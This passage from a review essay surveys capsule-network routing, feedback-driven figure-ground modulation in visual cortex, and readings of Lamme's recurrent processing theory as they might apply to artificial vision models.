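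That result did not lead to capsule networks that could compete on large collections of photographs. *Learning with Capsules*, a 2022 survey, describes the models as inefficient and often hard to train. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best capsule network reached 60.07% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard large benchmark, while the best transformers and convolutional networks reached about 90%.

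Mitterreiter and colleagues also tested whether routing assembles different wholes from the same parts, as its designers intended. If it did, a lower capsule would send its output to different higher capsules in different images. They trained 121 architectures and measured how much the couplings varied from one image to another. In a network with four routing layers, the capsules in the second and third layers each had fewer than two effective destinations on average. Many capsules had also stopped responding to any image, and only about six of the sixteen in the fourth layer remained in use. They attribute this to gradients that become too small during training to keep all the capsules learning.

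These findings weaken the case for routing as top-down control in deeper capsule networks. If a lower capsule sends its output to nearly the same higher capsules in every image, their current state has little influence on the routing. The study compared images rather than successive rounds on one image, so the couplings may still have changed during routing, but they ended at similar values across images. The last routing layer varied more, probably because the classification error trains it directly, and the original digit network's only routing layer is of this kind.

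Research on objects has largely moved to other designs. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) describes slots as "universal" capsules, since a slot can hold any object. In 2021, Hinton proposed a successor, GLOM, which represents parts and wholes without routing. *Modern GLOM* (2026) criticises the older approach for expecting training to settle a separate decision for each part-whole pair, and instead predicts a copy of the whole at each part.

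Capsule routing is still used, mainly in specialised applications. *Multi-Scale Fruit Capsules* (2026) uses it to recognise fruit, and *Capsule Network-Based Multimodal Fusion for Mortgage Risk Assessment from Unstructured Data Sources* (2025) uses three rounds of the standard procedure to assess loans. *FastCaps* (2025) prunes the network and simplifies the routing arithmetic to run faster on programmable chips. All three keep the basic 2017 scheme, in which the loop adjusts the couplings by comparing the higher capsules' outputs with the lower capsules' predictions.

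## What does feedback do to responses in early visual cortex?

In a capsule network, the handle capsule gives the same output whether routing assigns the handle to a cup or to a bucket. In V1, by contrast, a neuron's response to a short line depends on whether the line belongs to a figure or to the background, and this difference often emerges less than a tenth of a second after the image appears. The evidence from recordings is fairly clear, but it is harder to show that feedback causes the difference, and harder still to show that the difference has anything to do with seeing.

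### The same lines, a stronger response

Lamme (1995), in *The neurophysiology of figure-ground segregation in primary visual cortex*, recorded from V1 in awake macaques viewing a screen full of short line segments or moving dots. In one square patch, the lines had a different orientation or the dots moved in a different direction, which made the patch stand out as a figure. The monkeys had learned to move their eyes to it. A V1 receptive field typically covers about one degree of the visual field, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. A neuron whose receptive field lies well inside the patch therefore receives input from only a few lines, and those lines alone don't show that they are part of a figure.

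Experimenters can also swap the two textures between trials, as Klink, Dagnino and colleagues did with a similar task in *Distinct Feedforward and Feedback Effects of Microstimulation in Visual Cortex* (2017). For example, the figure has left-leaning lines on a right-leaning background in one trial and right-leaning lines on a left-leaning background in another. Across both arrangements, the neuron's receptive field contains the same lines in the figure condition as in the background condition, so any difference in its average response must come from outside the receptive field.

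Lamme found that almost every cell responded more strongly to lines in the figure than to lines in the background. This difference, called figure-ground modulation, is absent from the first part of the response. *Proto-Object Based Saliency Model With Texture Detection Channel*, a modelling paper that summarises the experiment, puts the enhancement 30 to 40 milliseconds after the initial response. In Klink and colleagues' recordings, V1 began to respond about 40 milliseconds after a texture appeared, so the modulation would start at roughly 70 to 80 milliseconds.

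Surround suppression could also explain a result like this. Many neurons in early visual cortex respond less when a larger pattern surrounds the stimulus in their receptive field. *The Effects of Context and Attention on Spiking Activity* explains that a surround with the same orientation as the centre suppresses the response more than one at right angles to it. A small figure on a contrasting background would escape some of this suppression, so its lines would produce a stronger response even if no part of the brain had identified them as a figure.

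Lamme's data are evidence that this is not the whole explanation. Responses were enhanced wherever the receptive field lay inside the figure, but not when it lay outside, even close to the border. A mechanism that only detected a local difference in texture should have responded on both sides of the border. Zipser, Lamme and Schiller followed this up in 1996. *Integration*, Lamme's later account, reports that the modulation always matched the perceptual interpretation of the display, with larger responses whenever the region in the receptive field was perceived as figure.

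The effect extends beyond filled shapes. Roelfsema, Lamme and Spekreijse reported in 1998 that when monkeys traced one curve and ignored another, V1 neurons responded more strongly to segments of the traced curve. This task is closer to the problem of the book behind the cup, since the monkey has to treat separate bits of contour as one thing. But in most of these tasks the figure is the thing the monkey has to look at next, and Klink and colleagues cite evidence that figure enhancement in V1 is stronger when the monkey attends to the figure than when it attends elsewhere. Some of the recorded enhancement may therefore reflect attention to an object rather than the grouping that produced the object.

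Similar delays occur in other animals and areas. *Figure-ground perception in the awake mouse and neuronal activity* reports average latencies in mouse V1 of 52 milliseconds for the first response and 72 for figure-ground modulation. Among 85 single neurons, responses in the first 80 milliseconds did not differ significantly between figure and ground. In monkey V4, *Population coding of figure and ground in natural image patches* reports latencies of 52.5 milliseconds for the first response and 79.4 for the figure-ground signal, using patches of natural images instead of artificial textures.

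### Does the late response go with seeing?

Anaesthesia provides a crude test of whether the late activity contributes to conscious seeing, because it removes awareness while signals from the eye still reach the cortex. Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse (1998) reported that anaesthesia suppresses figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex, as one would expect if the late activity did contribute. But anaesthetics affect much of the brain at once, so they might suppress both this activity and awareness without either depending on the other.

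In 2001, Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme made a better comparison by keeping the stimulus the same and comparing trials on which awake monkeys detected a figure with trials on which they missed it. According to Klink and colleagues' summary, the enhancement of the figure in V1 can be completely absent when a monkey fails to perceive the figure.

Masking makes a stimulus invisible by showing another pattern, the mask, soon after it. Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse found in 2002 that a mask interrupts figure-ground signals in monkey V1. Using scalp electrodes in human volunteers, Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme found in 2007 that masking disrupts later activity attributed to feedback. Early activity largely survived in both studies. However, the mask triggers its own feedforward sweep through the same neurons, so it may disturb several things besides feedback.

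The evidence is mixed. In 2018 van Vugt and colleagues recorded from monkeys that reported whether they had seen a faint stimulus. They found strong activity in visual cortex both when the monkeys reported the stimulus and when they missed it, so a strong response there does not guarantee a report.

Klink and colleagues also report a smaller, similar result. Weak electrical stimulation of V1 can produce a phosphene, an artificial spot of light. The researchers trained monkeys to detect the pulses, then compared detected and missed pulses of the same current. V4 became active after both, with a very similar time course and strength. This fits Lamme's claim that activity can travel up the visual hierarchy without producing awareness, but it doesn't explain why the monkeys detected some pulses and missed others.

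Lamme separates experience from report, so he could say that van Vugt's monkeys saw some of the stimuli they failed to report. But failure to report was also the evidence that Supèr's monkeys did not see the figure on missed trials. If a monkey can see a stimulus without reporting it, the loss of modulation on missed trials is no longer good evidence that modulation goes with experience. Modulation might instead go with whatever allows the animal to respond. The two experiments don't flatly contradict each other, because van Vugt's measured a strong response to a faint stimulus and Supèr's measured an extra response to a figure.

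### Why timing is not enough

A late signal in V1 could have come back from V4, spread sideways within V1 along horizontal axons, or arrived by a slow route through the thalamus. Nurminen, Merlin and colleagues (2018), in *Top-down feedback controls spatial summation and response amplitude in primate visual cortex*, note that feedback connections conduct signals about ten times faster than horizontal axons do. A delay of 30 milliseconds is therefore compatible with either feedback or sideways spread.

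Researchers who measure latencies often acknowledge that timing alone may not show whether a response depends on feedback. The study of natural image patches in V4 includes this caveat about its figure-ground signal. *The Time Course of Segmentation and Cue-Selectivity in the Human Visual Cortex* found late responses in human V1 that followed earlier responses in higher areas, but describes this pattern as "only suggestive of feedback" because it had not established a functional link between the areas.

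Lesions give somewhat stronger evidence. *Proto-Object Based Saliency Model* summarizes work in which damage to V3 or higher areas abolished the enhancement across the figure's surface but left the enhancement at its border. This suggests at least two processes, because the surface signal needs areas well above V1, while the border signal could come from V2 or from interactions within V1. The study of human visual cortex also cites work in which removing V4, but not V2, severely impaired the perception of texture-defined and illusory contours. An illusory contour is an edge that people see where the image has none, as when gaps in a few discs suggest the outline of a square.

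But a lesion stops everything the damaged area did, including sending signals to higher areas, and the rest of the brain has time to adjust. Isolating feedback requires a brief intervention, ideally one confined to the connections from higher areas to lower ones.

### Interfering with the signal

Klink and colleagues implanted electrode arrays in V1 and V4 of macaques. A short train of electrical pulses briefly excites neurons near the electrode and then suppresses them for about 70 milliseconds. The experimenters could therefore disturb one area at different stages of the response to a texture and record the effect in the other.

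Stimulating V1 excited 91% of the recording sites in V4, most strongly while the screen was still blank. Stimulating V4 150 milliseconds after the texture appeared significantly reduced V1 activity in 109 of 289 pairings of a V4 site with a V1 site, and increased it in only 13. The reduction began 30 to 40 milliseconds after the first pulse, about when V4's own activity dropped. Pulses earlier in the visual response had much less effect.

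The fall could mean that V4 had activated inhibitory neurons in V1. Klink and colleagues think it more likely that V4 had been supporting the late response in V1 and that suppressing V4 removed this support. The timing fits this explanation, and so does the weak effect on the early response, which depends mainly on input from the thalamus. V1 and V4 have few direct connections, so the influence probably passed through V2 or structures below the cortex.

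The suppression was only partly tied to figure-ground organisation. It was strong where the receptive field fell on the figure and much weaker where it fell on nearby background, even at sites with similar levels of activity. But it was just as strong for a uniform texture with no figure in it. V4 therefore seems to support V1's response to texture generally, not just to figures, but to give little or no support to the response to background next to a figure. The average effect was also small, a few hundredths of the normalised visual response. The currents were deliberately weak, and the researchers report that stimulation left the monkeys' accuracy unchanged, so the experiment shows that feedback affects V1 but not that stimulation impaired the monkeys' vision.

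An earlier experiment from the same laboratory counts against the idea that any disturbance of feedback to V1 will noticeably disturb perception. In Dagnino, Gariel-Mathis and Roelfsema (2014), *Microstimulation of area V4 has little effect on spatial attention*, V4 stimulation also had little effect on whether monkeys perceived phosphenes evoked in V1. This evidence is limited, because perceiving a phosphene does not require separating figure from ground, and weak stimulation might not disrupt feedback enough.

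Optogenetics is more selective. Researchers use a virus to make chosen neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, then switch off parts of those neurons with a laser. Nurminen and colleagues put such a protein into V2 neurons in three marmosets and shone the laser on V1, where the fibres from V2 end. This silenced the feedback from V2 to V1 but not the cell bodies in V2.

The animals viewed gratings of different sizes. With feedback reduced, receptive fields (measured as the grating size that produced the strongest response) grew by an average of 56%, from 1.27 to 1.83 degrees across. Responses to gratings that just filled the original receptive field fell by 32%. Responses to somewhat larger gratings rose by 29%, because they caused less surround suppression. Very large gratings suppressed responses as much as before, presumably because feedback from V3 and MT, which covers a wider region,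 was still intact. At higher laser power, average responses fell significantly further in 11 of 14 neurons.

These marmosets were under anaesthesia. If they were unconscious, then feedback from V2 can modulate V1 without any experience. This is compatible with the 1998 result, despite the apparent tension, because anaesthesia could abolish the feedback involved in figure-ground signals and spare the feedback that shapes receptive fields. Someone who accepts RPT could also argue that a single pathway at work in an anaesthetised animal falls short of the recurrent interactions the theory describes. But the result does rule out treating every change that V2 causes in V1 as a sign of conscious seeing.

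Debes and Dragoi (2023), in *Suppressing feedback signals to visual cortex abolishes attentional modulation*, used a similar approach in awake monkeys, silencing the endings of V4 fibres in V1 during a spatial attention task. This lowered the gain of individual V1 neurons and made the V1 population encode the stimulus less accurately. The effects carried over to V4, which receives signals originating in V1. This is good evidence that feedback to V1 affects later processing, though the task did not test the separation of figures from backgrounds.

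The most direct test of figure-ground perception so far used mice. Kirchberger, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *The essential role of recurrent processing for figure-ground perception in mice*, found that silencing V1 during the delayed part of its response prevented the animals from telling figure from ground, and that silencing higher visual areas reduced figure-ground modulation in V1.

These experiments don't establish that the animals needed the figure-ground signal that feedback produces in V1. Switching off V1 late in its response removes all of its late activity, including the part that carries no figure-ground signal, so the animals might have failed because they lacked a sustained image. Silencing a whole higher area also affects more than its feedback to V1. Mice may also be a poor model for human vision in these tasks. *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual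 segmentation* reports that mice trained to find figures moving in the opposite direction to their background resorted to memorising particular textures, while macaques, humans and mouse lemurs could find the figures whatever the texture.

| Experiment | Animals | Intervention | Effect in V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klink and colleagues | Awake macaques, texture task | Electrical pulses in V4, which then goes quiet | Late response falls, more for the figure than for nearby background |
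| Nurminen and colleagues | Anaesthetised marmosets, gratings | Laser silences V2 fibres where they end in V1 | Receptive fields 56% wider, responses to small gratings 32% lower, responses to somewhat larger ones 29% higher |
| Debes and Dragoi | Awake monkeys, attention task | Silencing of V4 fibres where they end in V1 | Lower gain and less accurate encoding |
| Kirchberger and colleagues | Mice, figure-ground task | Silencing of higher visual areas | Less figure-ground modulation |

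Together, these experiments make it very likely that feedback changes activity in V1 and likely that it contributes to figure-ground modulation. There is much less evidence that this contribution is necessary for seeing, and most of it comes from mice.

### Multiplying, adding and suppressing

Suppose one neuron fires 40 times a second in response to an edge, a second fires 10 times, and a third has nothing in its receptive field and doesn't fire. Feedback that multiplies responses by 1.2 would give 48, 12 and 0. Feedback that adds 8 would give 48, 18 and 8. Recording from the first neuron alone couldn't distinguish the two kinds of feedback, but recording from the third could, because only additive feedback can make it respond.

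In monkeys, the evidence mostly favours the view that feedback does something like multiply responses in early visual cortex. Debes and Dragoi describe their effect as a change in gain. Klink and colleagues describe feedforward connections as driving and feedback connections as modulatory, because V4 stimulation mainly affected activity that a visual stimulus had already produced. However, pulses that arrived 20 milliseconds before the texture slightly excited V1.

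Feedback seems to act differently in mice, where it gives some V1 neurons what amounts to a second receptive field outside the first. These neurons respond, after a delay, to a pattern around an empty grey patch, and silencing higher areas weakens the responses. *Contextual drive of neuronal responses in mouse V1* reports that this activity was strongest when the animal perceived the patch as a figure in front of its background, and weaker when the patch looked like a hole. A published review of Cuevas and colleagues' *Stimulus-specificity of surround-induced responses in primary visual cortex* notes that in classical experiments in monkeys and cats, by contrast, stimuli in the surround generally changed a response to something in the centre but did not produce one on their own.

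Feedback can also suppress responses. Nurminen and colleagues found that V2 feedback normally strengthened cells' responses to small gratings and weakened the same cells' responses to somewhat larger ones. They reproduced the main pattern with a simple network in which all the feedback is excitatory but excites inhibitory neurons as well. The inhibitory neurons become active only when the total input is large enough, so feedback strengthens the response to a small grating, while a large grating provides enough input to trigger inhibition.

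In the mouse, figures increase the activity of VIP cells, a class of inhibitory neuron, and reduce the activity of another class, somatostatin cells. With less inhibition from the somatostatin cells, the excitatory pyramidal neurons respond more. Kirchberger and colleagues found that silencing VIP cells reduced figure-ground modulation, which supports this account. Feedback can therefore enhance the response to a figure by reducing inhibition.

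Neurons can respond less to the background as well as more to the figure. In Klink and colleagues' recordings, responses to background close to the figure were weaker than responses to a uniform texture, while responses to background more than seven degrees away were unaffected. *Figure-ground responsive fields of monkey V4 neurons estimated from natural image patches* cites evidence that figure enhancement and background suppression are separate processes in V1 and V4. In a brain-imaging study of people, *Occipital network for figure/ground organization* found background suppression in V1 and V2 together with strong activity in the motion area MT and its neighbours, and both disappeared when the display had no figure. The study attributes the suppression to feedback from the motion area, but imaging can only show that the suppression and the motion-area activity occurred together.

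### Which layers change?

The cortex has six layers. Signals from lower areas arrive mainly in layer 4, the middle layer, while feedback largely avoids it and ends in the layers above and in layer 5 below. Researchers can therefore use layers as well as timing to separate the two. Klink and colleagues cite recordings in which texture-defined figures caused extra input to V1's superficial layers and layer 5, as one would expect of feedback. Debes and Dragoi found their effects mainly in the superficial layers.

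Results in humans only partly match the monkey recordings. *Feedback contribution to surface motion perception in the human early visual cortex* found the top-down signal strongest towards the surface of V1 but not in the deep layers. One reason may be that functional magnetic resonance imaging is more sensitive to the input neurons receive than to their firing, which the monkey electrodes measured.

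Feedback also affects layers it doesn't reach directly. In Nurminen and colleagues' marmosets, the largest average increase in receptive field size was in layer 4, from 1.31 to 2.26 degrees, compared with 1.23 to 1.53 in the layers above. The effect must have reached layer 4 through other layers. A brain-like model would therefore not need to send feedback to every unit in its early stages, because connections within those stages could spread the effect.

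### What a model would have to share

The physiology suggests four properties to look for in an artificial network. Each can be tested by measuring the responses of the network's early units, much as a physiologist would measure responses in V1.

1. **The same input.** The comparison has to hold constant whatever falls inside the unit's receptive field, such as a short vertical edge that belongs to the book in one image and to the wallpaper in another. *Disinhibitory signaling enables flexible coding of top-down information in cortical networks*, which reanalyses mouse recordings, relies on this control to attribute differences in V1 activity to the surrounding image. It is harder to apply to a vision transformer, in which a unit may depend on the whole image from an early layer onwards.

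2. **A later change in the same unit.** The first response should be roughly the same in both images and then diverge while each image stays on the screen. "Later" here means a later moment in the life of one unit. A difference that first appears in a deeper layer would only show that the deeper layer computes something new.

3. **Dependence on object assignment.** The change should follow the network's division of the scene. If the same edge switches from figure to background, its late response should change accordingly. MetaSlot's random noise, which ignores the contents of the slots, would fail this test. The change could be an increase for the figure, a decrease for the background or both, since the animal data include each.

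4. **Loss when feedback stops.** Cutting the path from later stages to earlier ones should reduce the late difference and leave the first response largely intact. The animal experiments found reductions, so a complete loss would be too strict a requirement. If the difference survived the cut undiminished, it would have to come from the feedforward pass or from horizontal connections, which Lamme also counts as recurrent.

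## What does recurrent processing theory require of a visual system?

Lamme made many of the recordings that link late activity in V1 to figures, and in the debate paper by Mudrik and colleagues he says RPT began with such observations. This makes the theory awkward to apply outside the primate brain, because the recordings describe neurons in particular areas at particular times, and we have to decide which of those details the theory requires and which are specific to monkeys. Lamme's statements over about 25 years support more than one answer.

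### Four stages of processing

Lamme divides the brain's response to an image into four stages. In the first, a feedforward sweep passes through visual areas in roughly the first 100 milliseconds. In the second, at about 200 milliseconds, the sweep may reach frontal motor areas, where the brain prepares actions. The third begins around the same time, when higher visual areas exchange signals with lower ones. In the fourth, this exchange spreads to frontal areas and much of the rest of the brain, and the person can remember and report what they saw.

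The second and third stages overlap in time. Lamme's diagram arranges all four stages on two independent axes. One is depth, or how far activity travels from visual areas towards frontal ones. The other is whether processing is purely feedforward or also recurrent.

| | Feedforward only | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| **Shallow (visual areas)** | Stage 1: extracts features; unconscious | Stage 3: groups features into objects; conscious, but not necessarily reportable |
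| **Deep (reaches frontal areas)** | Stage 2: prepares or inhibits actions; unconscious | Stage 4: supports memory and report; conscious and reportable |

In this scheme, attention determines how deeply a stimulus is processed but not whether the processing is conscious. Lamme cites a 2008 experiment by van Gaal and colleagues in which stimuli that people did not consciously see still engaged frontal regions that inhibit responses, which would be stage 2 processing. An experience that goes unreported because attention is elsewhere would be stage 3.

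Global workspace theory ties consciousness to the broadcasting of information across the brain, and so places it at the fourth stage. Higher-order theories hold that the brain must also represent or monitor its own perceptual states. RPT requires neither broadcasting nor self-monitoring, so whether a visual system meets its requirements depends on what the third stage consists of.

### Signals between levels

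Lamme's description of the third stage supports the anatomical reading almost directly, because higher neurons act on lower ones and contextual modulation is the sign of this. Lamme had already written in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006) that conscious experience seems to need recurrent processing in which high-level and low-level areas interact. In the debate, he illustrates this with a 2012 study in which Fahrenfort and colleagues examined the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. The region responded even to faces that people could not see, and people saw a face only when the region also interacted with lower visual areas.

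In his 2006 paper, Lamme suggests defining consciousness as recurrent processing, though he says he is defending the approach and doesn't claim that this definition is ultimately correct.

The anatomical reading may be too narrow, because the caption to Lamme's diagram describes recurrent interactions as running through horizontal connections within areas *or* feedback from higher to lower areas. Taken literally, this would admit a system whose early units influence only their neighbours and receive nothing from later stages. *The role of recurrent processing and NMDA receptor functioning*, a thesis on conscious perception, instead treats lateral and recurrent processing as separate categories. It uses contrast as a marker of feedforward processing, the alignment of edges as a marker of lateral processing, and the Kanizsa illusion, in which gaps in discs suggest a shape, as a marker of recurrent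 processing. Lamme's "or" is probably weak evidence for the broader reading, since his main description of the third stage mentions only signals from higher levels to lower ones.

His table entry for the theory's key computational feature is looser still. It refers to "interactions between units representing individual features" and names no area, level or direction. A V1 neuron tuned to an edge and a V4 neuron tuned to a colour could interact in this sense, and so could two V1 neurons. Simple pooling presumably doesn't count, because it occurs throughout the feedforward sweep and the table lists these interactions under recurrent processing. In a feedforward network, a cup unit may combine the outputs of a rim unit and a handle unit, but the rim and handle units don't affect each other, and the cup unit doesn't affect either of them.

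### What the interactions achieve

The functional reading rests mainly on the same table's classification of RPT as a form of functionalism. Lamme's arguments in the debate also start from functions that a theory of conscious vision has to explain. Experience is unified, although dozens of areas process different aspects of an image. It goes beyond the input, for instance from wavelength to colour. It also resists knowledge, so people still see an illusion when they know it is one. On this account, recurrence matters because it carries out the grouping and inference behind these features. Lamme objects that theories emphasising the frontal lobes leave the features unexplained.

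Mudrik and Melloni, who mediated the debate and wrote up the discussion, give the strongest statement of the functional reading. They report that for RPT, the mere presence of perceptual organisation is enough to count a state as conscious. But they are comparing how the theories would *detect* consciousness, and their examples are experiments on people. Perceptual organisation may be a good sign of recurrence in a brain, where the two occur together, but it might be a poor sign in a machine that organises images some other way.

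Lamme's answer in the debate to what would refute RPT is also hard to reconcile with the functional reading. He says it would be a big challenge if purely feedforward processes could support conscious experience. But if only the functions mattered, a feedforward system that performed them would also be conscious, and this would not challenge the theory. Lamme could reply that he was talking about brains, where the theory does predict recurrence. That reply would be consistent, but it would make recurrence an empirical hypothesis about brains rather than part of what consciousness is, and RPT would then be fundamentally a theory about perceptual organisation.

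It is hard to separate the mechanism (recurrence) from the function (integration) in experiments on people, because the same manipulation tends to remove both. In 2017 Fahrenfort and colleagues showed people Kanizsa figures under masking and during the attentional blink, a period of about half a second after spotting one target in which people miss another. The researchers could decode the contrast of the discs from activity in visual cortex in both conditions. Masking disrupted their decoding of the illusion, but the blink did not. Lamme takes this as evidence that integration needs recurrence and doesn't critically depend on attention. However, masking interrupted recurrence and integration together, so we can't determine from this result which of them experience depends on.

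### Repeating an operation

Lamme's texts give the algorithmic reading the least support. He writes of "repeated back-and-forth interactions", but these are exchanges between levels of a hierarchy. The algorithmic reading comes mainly from researchers who later assessed AI systems and needed a version of the theory that could apply to software.

It relies on computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness. Mudrik and colleagues note that this is a stronger assumption than functionalism in general, and in their table they list RPT as committed only to the general kind. Under the stronger assumption, wiring matters only because of the computation it implements, so it is natural to look for recurrence in the algorithm.

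On its own, though, the algorithmic reading requires only that the same operation act repeatedly on a changing state. A simple method for finding the square root of 2 meets this requirement. We start with a guess of 1, replace it with the average of the guess and 2 divided by the guess, and repeat, which gives 1.5, then 1.417, then 1.414. Nobody would call this seeing, so a defender of the reading has to add that the state represents a scene and that the repetition helps to organise it. These additions come from the functional reading, and they make up most of what the amended reading requires.

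### Does feedback have to reach V1?

Lamme originally held that consciousness requires feedback all the way to V1. By the 2022 debate, he no longer thought this was necessary.

Lamme's 2006 survey lists three possible conclusions from blindsight: that experience depends on the ventral stream, on V1 itself, or on the interaction between V1 and higher areas. In monkeys with V1 damage, ventral areas stop responding to stimuli while MT still responds, which would fit the first conclusion. But in human patients, ventral areas respond too, without any reported experience, so ventral activity can't be enough for experience. Blindsight therefore doesn't settle whether experience depends on V1 itself or on its interaction with higher areas.

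Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) gives better evidence because researchers can control its timing. A magnetic pulse over the scalp disrupts the activity beneath it for a few milliseconds. A pulse over V1 about 100 milliseconds after an image appears disrupts awareness of the image, though people may still be able to guess its properties, as in blindsight. The sweep takes only about 10 milliseconds per level, so its first signals have left V1 well before then. Pulses over higher areas disrupt awareness at earlier times than pulses over V1 do. If V1 only passed signals upwards, its critical period should come first. Lamme infers that the V1 pulse acts mainly by disrupting signals returning to V1. He also cites Pascual-Leone and Walsh, who concluded in 2001 that fast feedback from the motion area to V1 is necessary for visual awareness.

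This is fairly good evidence that feedback to V1 contributes to ordinary human vision, but it doesn't show that every visual experience requires such feedback. Most visual input reaches the rest of visual cortex through V1, so a pulse there disrupts that input as well as the feedback. According to RPT's entry in the 2025 table, the basic mechanisms of experience could also extend to insects, which have no cerebral cortex and therefore no V1.

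Dropping V1 from the requirement makes blindsight harder to explain. Many higher areas survive in people with blindsight and presumably still have feedback connections with one another. Perhaps the exchanges between these areas are too weak without input from V1, or fail to organise the scene, but RPT doesn't yet specify a threshold. Mudrik and Melloni ask whether feedback from V2 to V1 would be enough or whether it has to involve the whole visual system up to inferotemporal cortex. They also ask how a single experience could come from loops that close at different times, since loops between neighbouring areas close sooner than long ones.

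Lamme's current position seems to require that areas representing larger wholes send signals to some area representing simpler features, but not to any particular one. An artificial network could therefore meet this requirement even if feedback never changes its first layer.

### Why isn't a two-neuron loop conscious?

Two neurons that excite each other form a recurrent loop. The spinal cord contains such loops, and some recurrence continues even in deeply unconscious states; for example, V2 still modulated V1 in anaesthetised marmosets. Lamme accepts that RPT has to specify what kind of recurrence experience requires, and how much. His *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018) connects this "missing ingredient problem" with panpsychism, the view that all beings or even lifeless objects have experience. Many theories seem to imply a good deal of panpsychism. We could accept that,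 or look for further ingredients that set a lower bound on which beings or devices are conscious.

Learning may be one requirement. According to the Hebb rule, a connection between two neurons changes when both are active at the same time, and recurrent processing creates that condition. Lamme argued in 2006 that stimuli therefore have a lasting effect on the brain only if they evoke recurrent processing, not just a feedforward sweep. He concluded that "we need consciousness to learn", and predicted that unreported learning should follow the colour a person experiences rather than the physical wavelength.

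The proposed molecular basis is the NMDA receptor, a protein through which neurons respond to the transmitter glutamate. It is important for changing the strength of connections. It responds fully only when the receiving neuron is already active, and its effect takes about 100 milliseconds to decay, longer than at most other receptors. These properties would suit a signal that arrives late and strengthens a response already under way. Lamme remains cautious, and the 2025 table qualifies both NMDA receptors and perceptual learning with the word "possibly".

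Stein and colleagues, in *A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent processing*, tested the idea by giving people memantine, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors. According to one of the paper's published reviews, the drug affected how well the researchers could decode the Kanizsa illusion from EEG, but not how well they could decode contrast or the continuation of contours. This suggests that NMDA receptors matter more for feedback than for feedforward or lateral processing. But the effect appeared only when the figures were unmasked, attended and relevant to the task. Lamme's third stage is supposed to be independent of attention, so the drug may have affected a later or wider form of recurrence than he means.

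Requiring learning or NMDA receptors would not exclude the two-neuron loop. Two neurons that excite each other can satisfy the Hebb rule, and neurons in the spinal cord also have NMDA receptors. A strict requirement for NMDA receptors would exclude every computer, which is hard to reconcile with functionalism. A functionalist could require only the learning, so that processing an image would have to change the system's connections.

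In his 2006 paper, Lamme also appeals to Giulio Tononi's proposal that consciousness is a system's capacity to integrate information. This capacity depends on how strongly the system's elements affect one another and on how many states the system can be in. A two-neuron loop has very few states, so its capacity would be very small. But the proposal belongs to integrated information theory, a rival to RPT whose supporters deny that a system's functions determine whether it is conscious.

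A simpler answer, closer to the 2025 table, is that recurrence counts only when it organises a percept, for example by separating a cup from a book. Recurrence between two neurons or within the spinal cord doesn't do this. This is probably Lamme's best way to repair the theory, but once the requirement includes such perceptual functions, a critic can ask what recurrence adds to them.

Lamme could also limit the claim to brains like ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Chalmers's definition of a neural correlate of consciousness, on which a neural state has to be sufficient for an experience only "under conditions C". Recurrence might then be sufficient in a working visual cortex but not in a spinal cord. This doesn't help much with machines, because nobody knows which features of the cortex belong among the conditions.

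### Is recurrence necessary, and is it enough?

A 2010 commentary on Lamme's work, *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?*, expresses doubt that recurrent processing is either necessary or sufficient. It suggests that people may consciously perceive the gist of a scene, such as that it shows a kitchen, through feedforward processing alone, in which case recurrent processing would not be necessary.

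Lamme agrees that the feedforward sweep extracts gist, which the 2025 table lists among its products, but denies that extracting gist is the same as experiencing it. Someone who glimpses a photograph and answers "kitchen" has had time for recurrent processing before answering, so a quick correct answer can't establish that the experience came from the sweep. To test whether recurrence is necessary, researchers would have to remove it and check whether the experience disappears. Lamme suggests trying to block feedback connections selectively with drugs or optogenetics, and accepts that RPT would be in serious trouble if conscious experience survived.

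The commentary cites studies of perceptual suppression as evidence against sufficiency. These studies found recurrent processing in visual cortex for objects the observer could not see. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* takes a middle position. It says there is strong evidence that recurrence may be necessary, but it is unclear whether recurrence is sufficient.

Lamme usually replies to evidence of recurrence without awareness by arguing that the observer had the experience but failed to report it. The 2006 paper describes a version of an experiment by Scholte and colleagues in which volunteers looked for white vowels in a stream of letters while textured squares sometimes appeared in the background. Half of the volunteers said afterwards that they had not seen the squares, but brain recordings still showed recurrent interactions between several visual areas in response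 to them. Lamme argues that these volunteers may have seen the squares and forgotten them.

He gives a similar account of Supèr and colleagues' monkeys. When the researchers increased the number of trials without a figure, the monkeys became more reluctant to report one, and the late V1 signals then appeared even on trials where a monkey failed to report the figure. In his view, the change raised the monkeys' standard for responding but need not have affected what they saw. This is reasonable, though other interpretations are possible.

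The reply works less well for perceptual suppression. In binocular rivalry, a common form of it, each eye receives a different image and the person sees only one at a time, alternating every few seconds. Lamme's 2006 survey separates manipulations that remove experience from those that may only prevent its report. It places rivalry in the first group and inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something outside the focus of attention, in the second. Lamme therefore can't easily claim that people experience the suppressed image without reporting it. He could question whether that image evokes recurrence at all, and the evidence he reviewed in 2006 was unclear. In monkeys, V1 cells responded to the suppressed image while inferotemporal cells responded only to the visible one, but in human brain imaging, V1 activity also followed the visible image. If the suppressed image does evoke recurrence,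 he would have to say that it is the wrong kind, which again raises the question of the missing ingredient.

In 2006, Lamme raised another doubt about whether feedback is necessary. Recurrent interactions always come with prolonged activity in high-level neurons, and how long face-selective cells stay active correlates strongly with how visible a masked face is. Feedback might therefore matter only because it keeps the higher neurons active, and a system that could sustain that activity in another way would not need it. Lamme proposed using TMS to interrupt the feedback to V1 while recording from face-selective cells in inferotemporal cortex. If the face became invisible while the cells stayed active, sustained high-level activity would not be enough. If the face remained visible, feedback to V1 would not be necessary, and the anatomical reading would have to depend on exchanges among higher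 areas.

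## Can models group objects without feedback to early features?

On the functional reading of RPT, slot attention and capsule routing should be judged by how well they organise a scene into objects. Good results on easy images are weak evidence, because a model can separate a red cube from a blue sphere by colour alone. A more informative test would use a case where grouping changes what people can see, and check whether a model's performance changes in the same way.

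### Crowding and uncrowding

A vernier is a pair of short vertical lines, one above the other, with a small sideways offset. People can easily report the direction of the offset even when they aren't looking straight at the lines. They do much worse when a square surrounds the vernier. This is an example of crowding, where nearby clutter makes something hard to identify.

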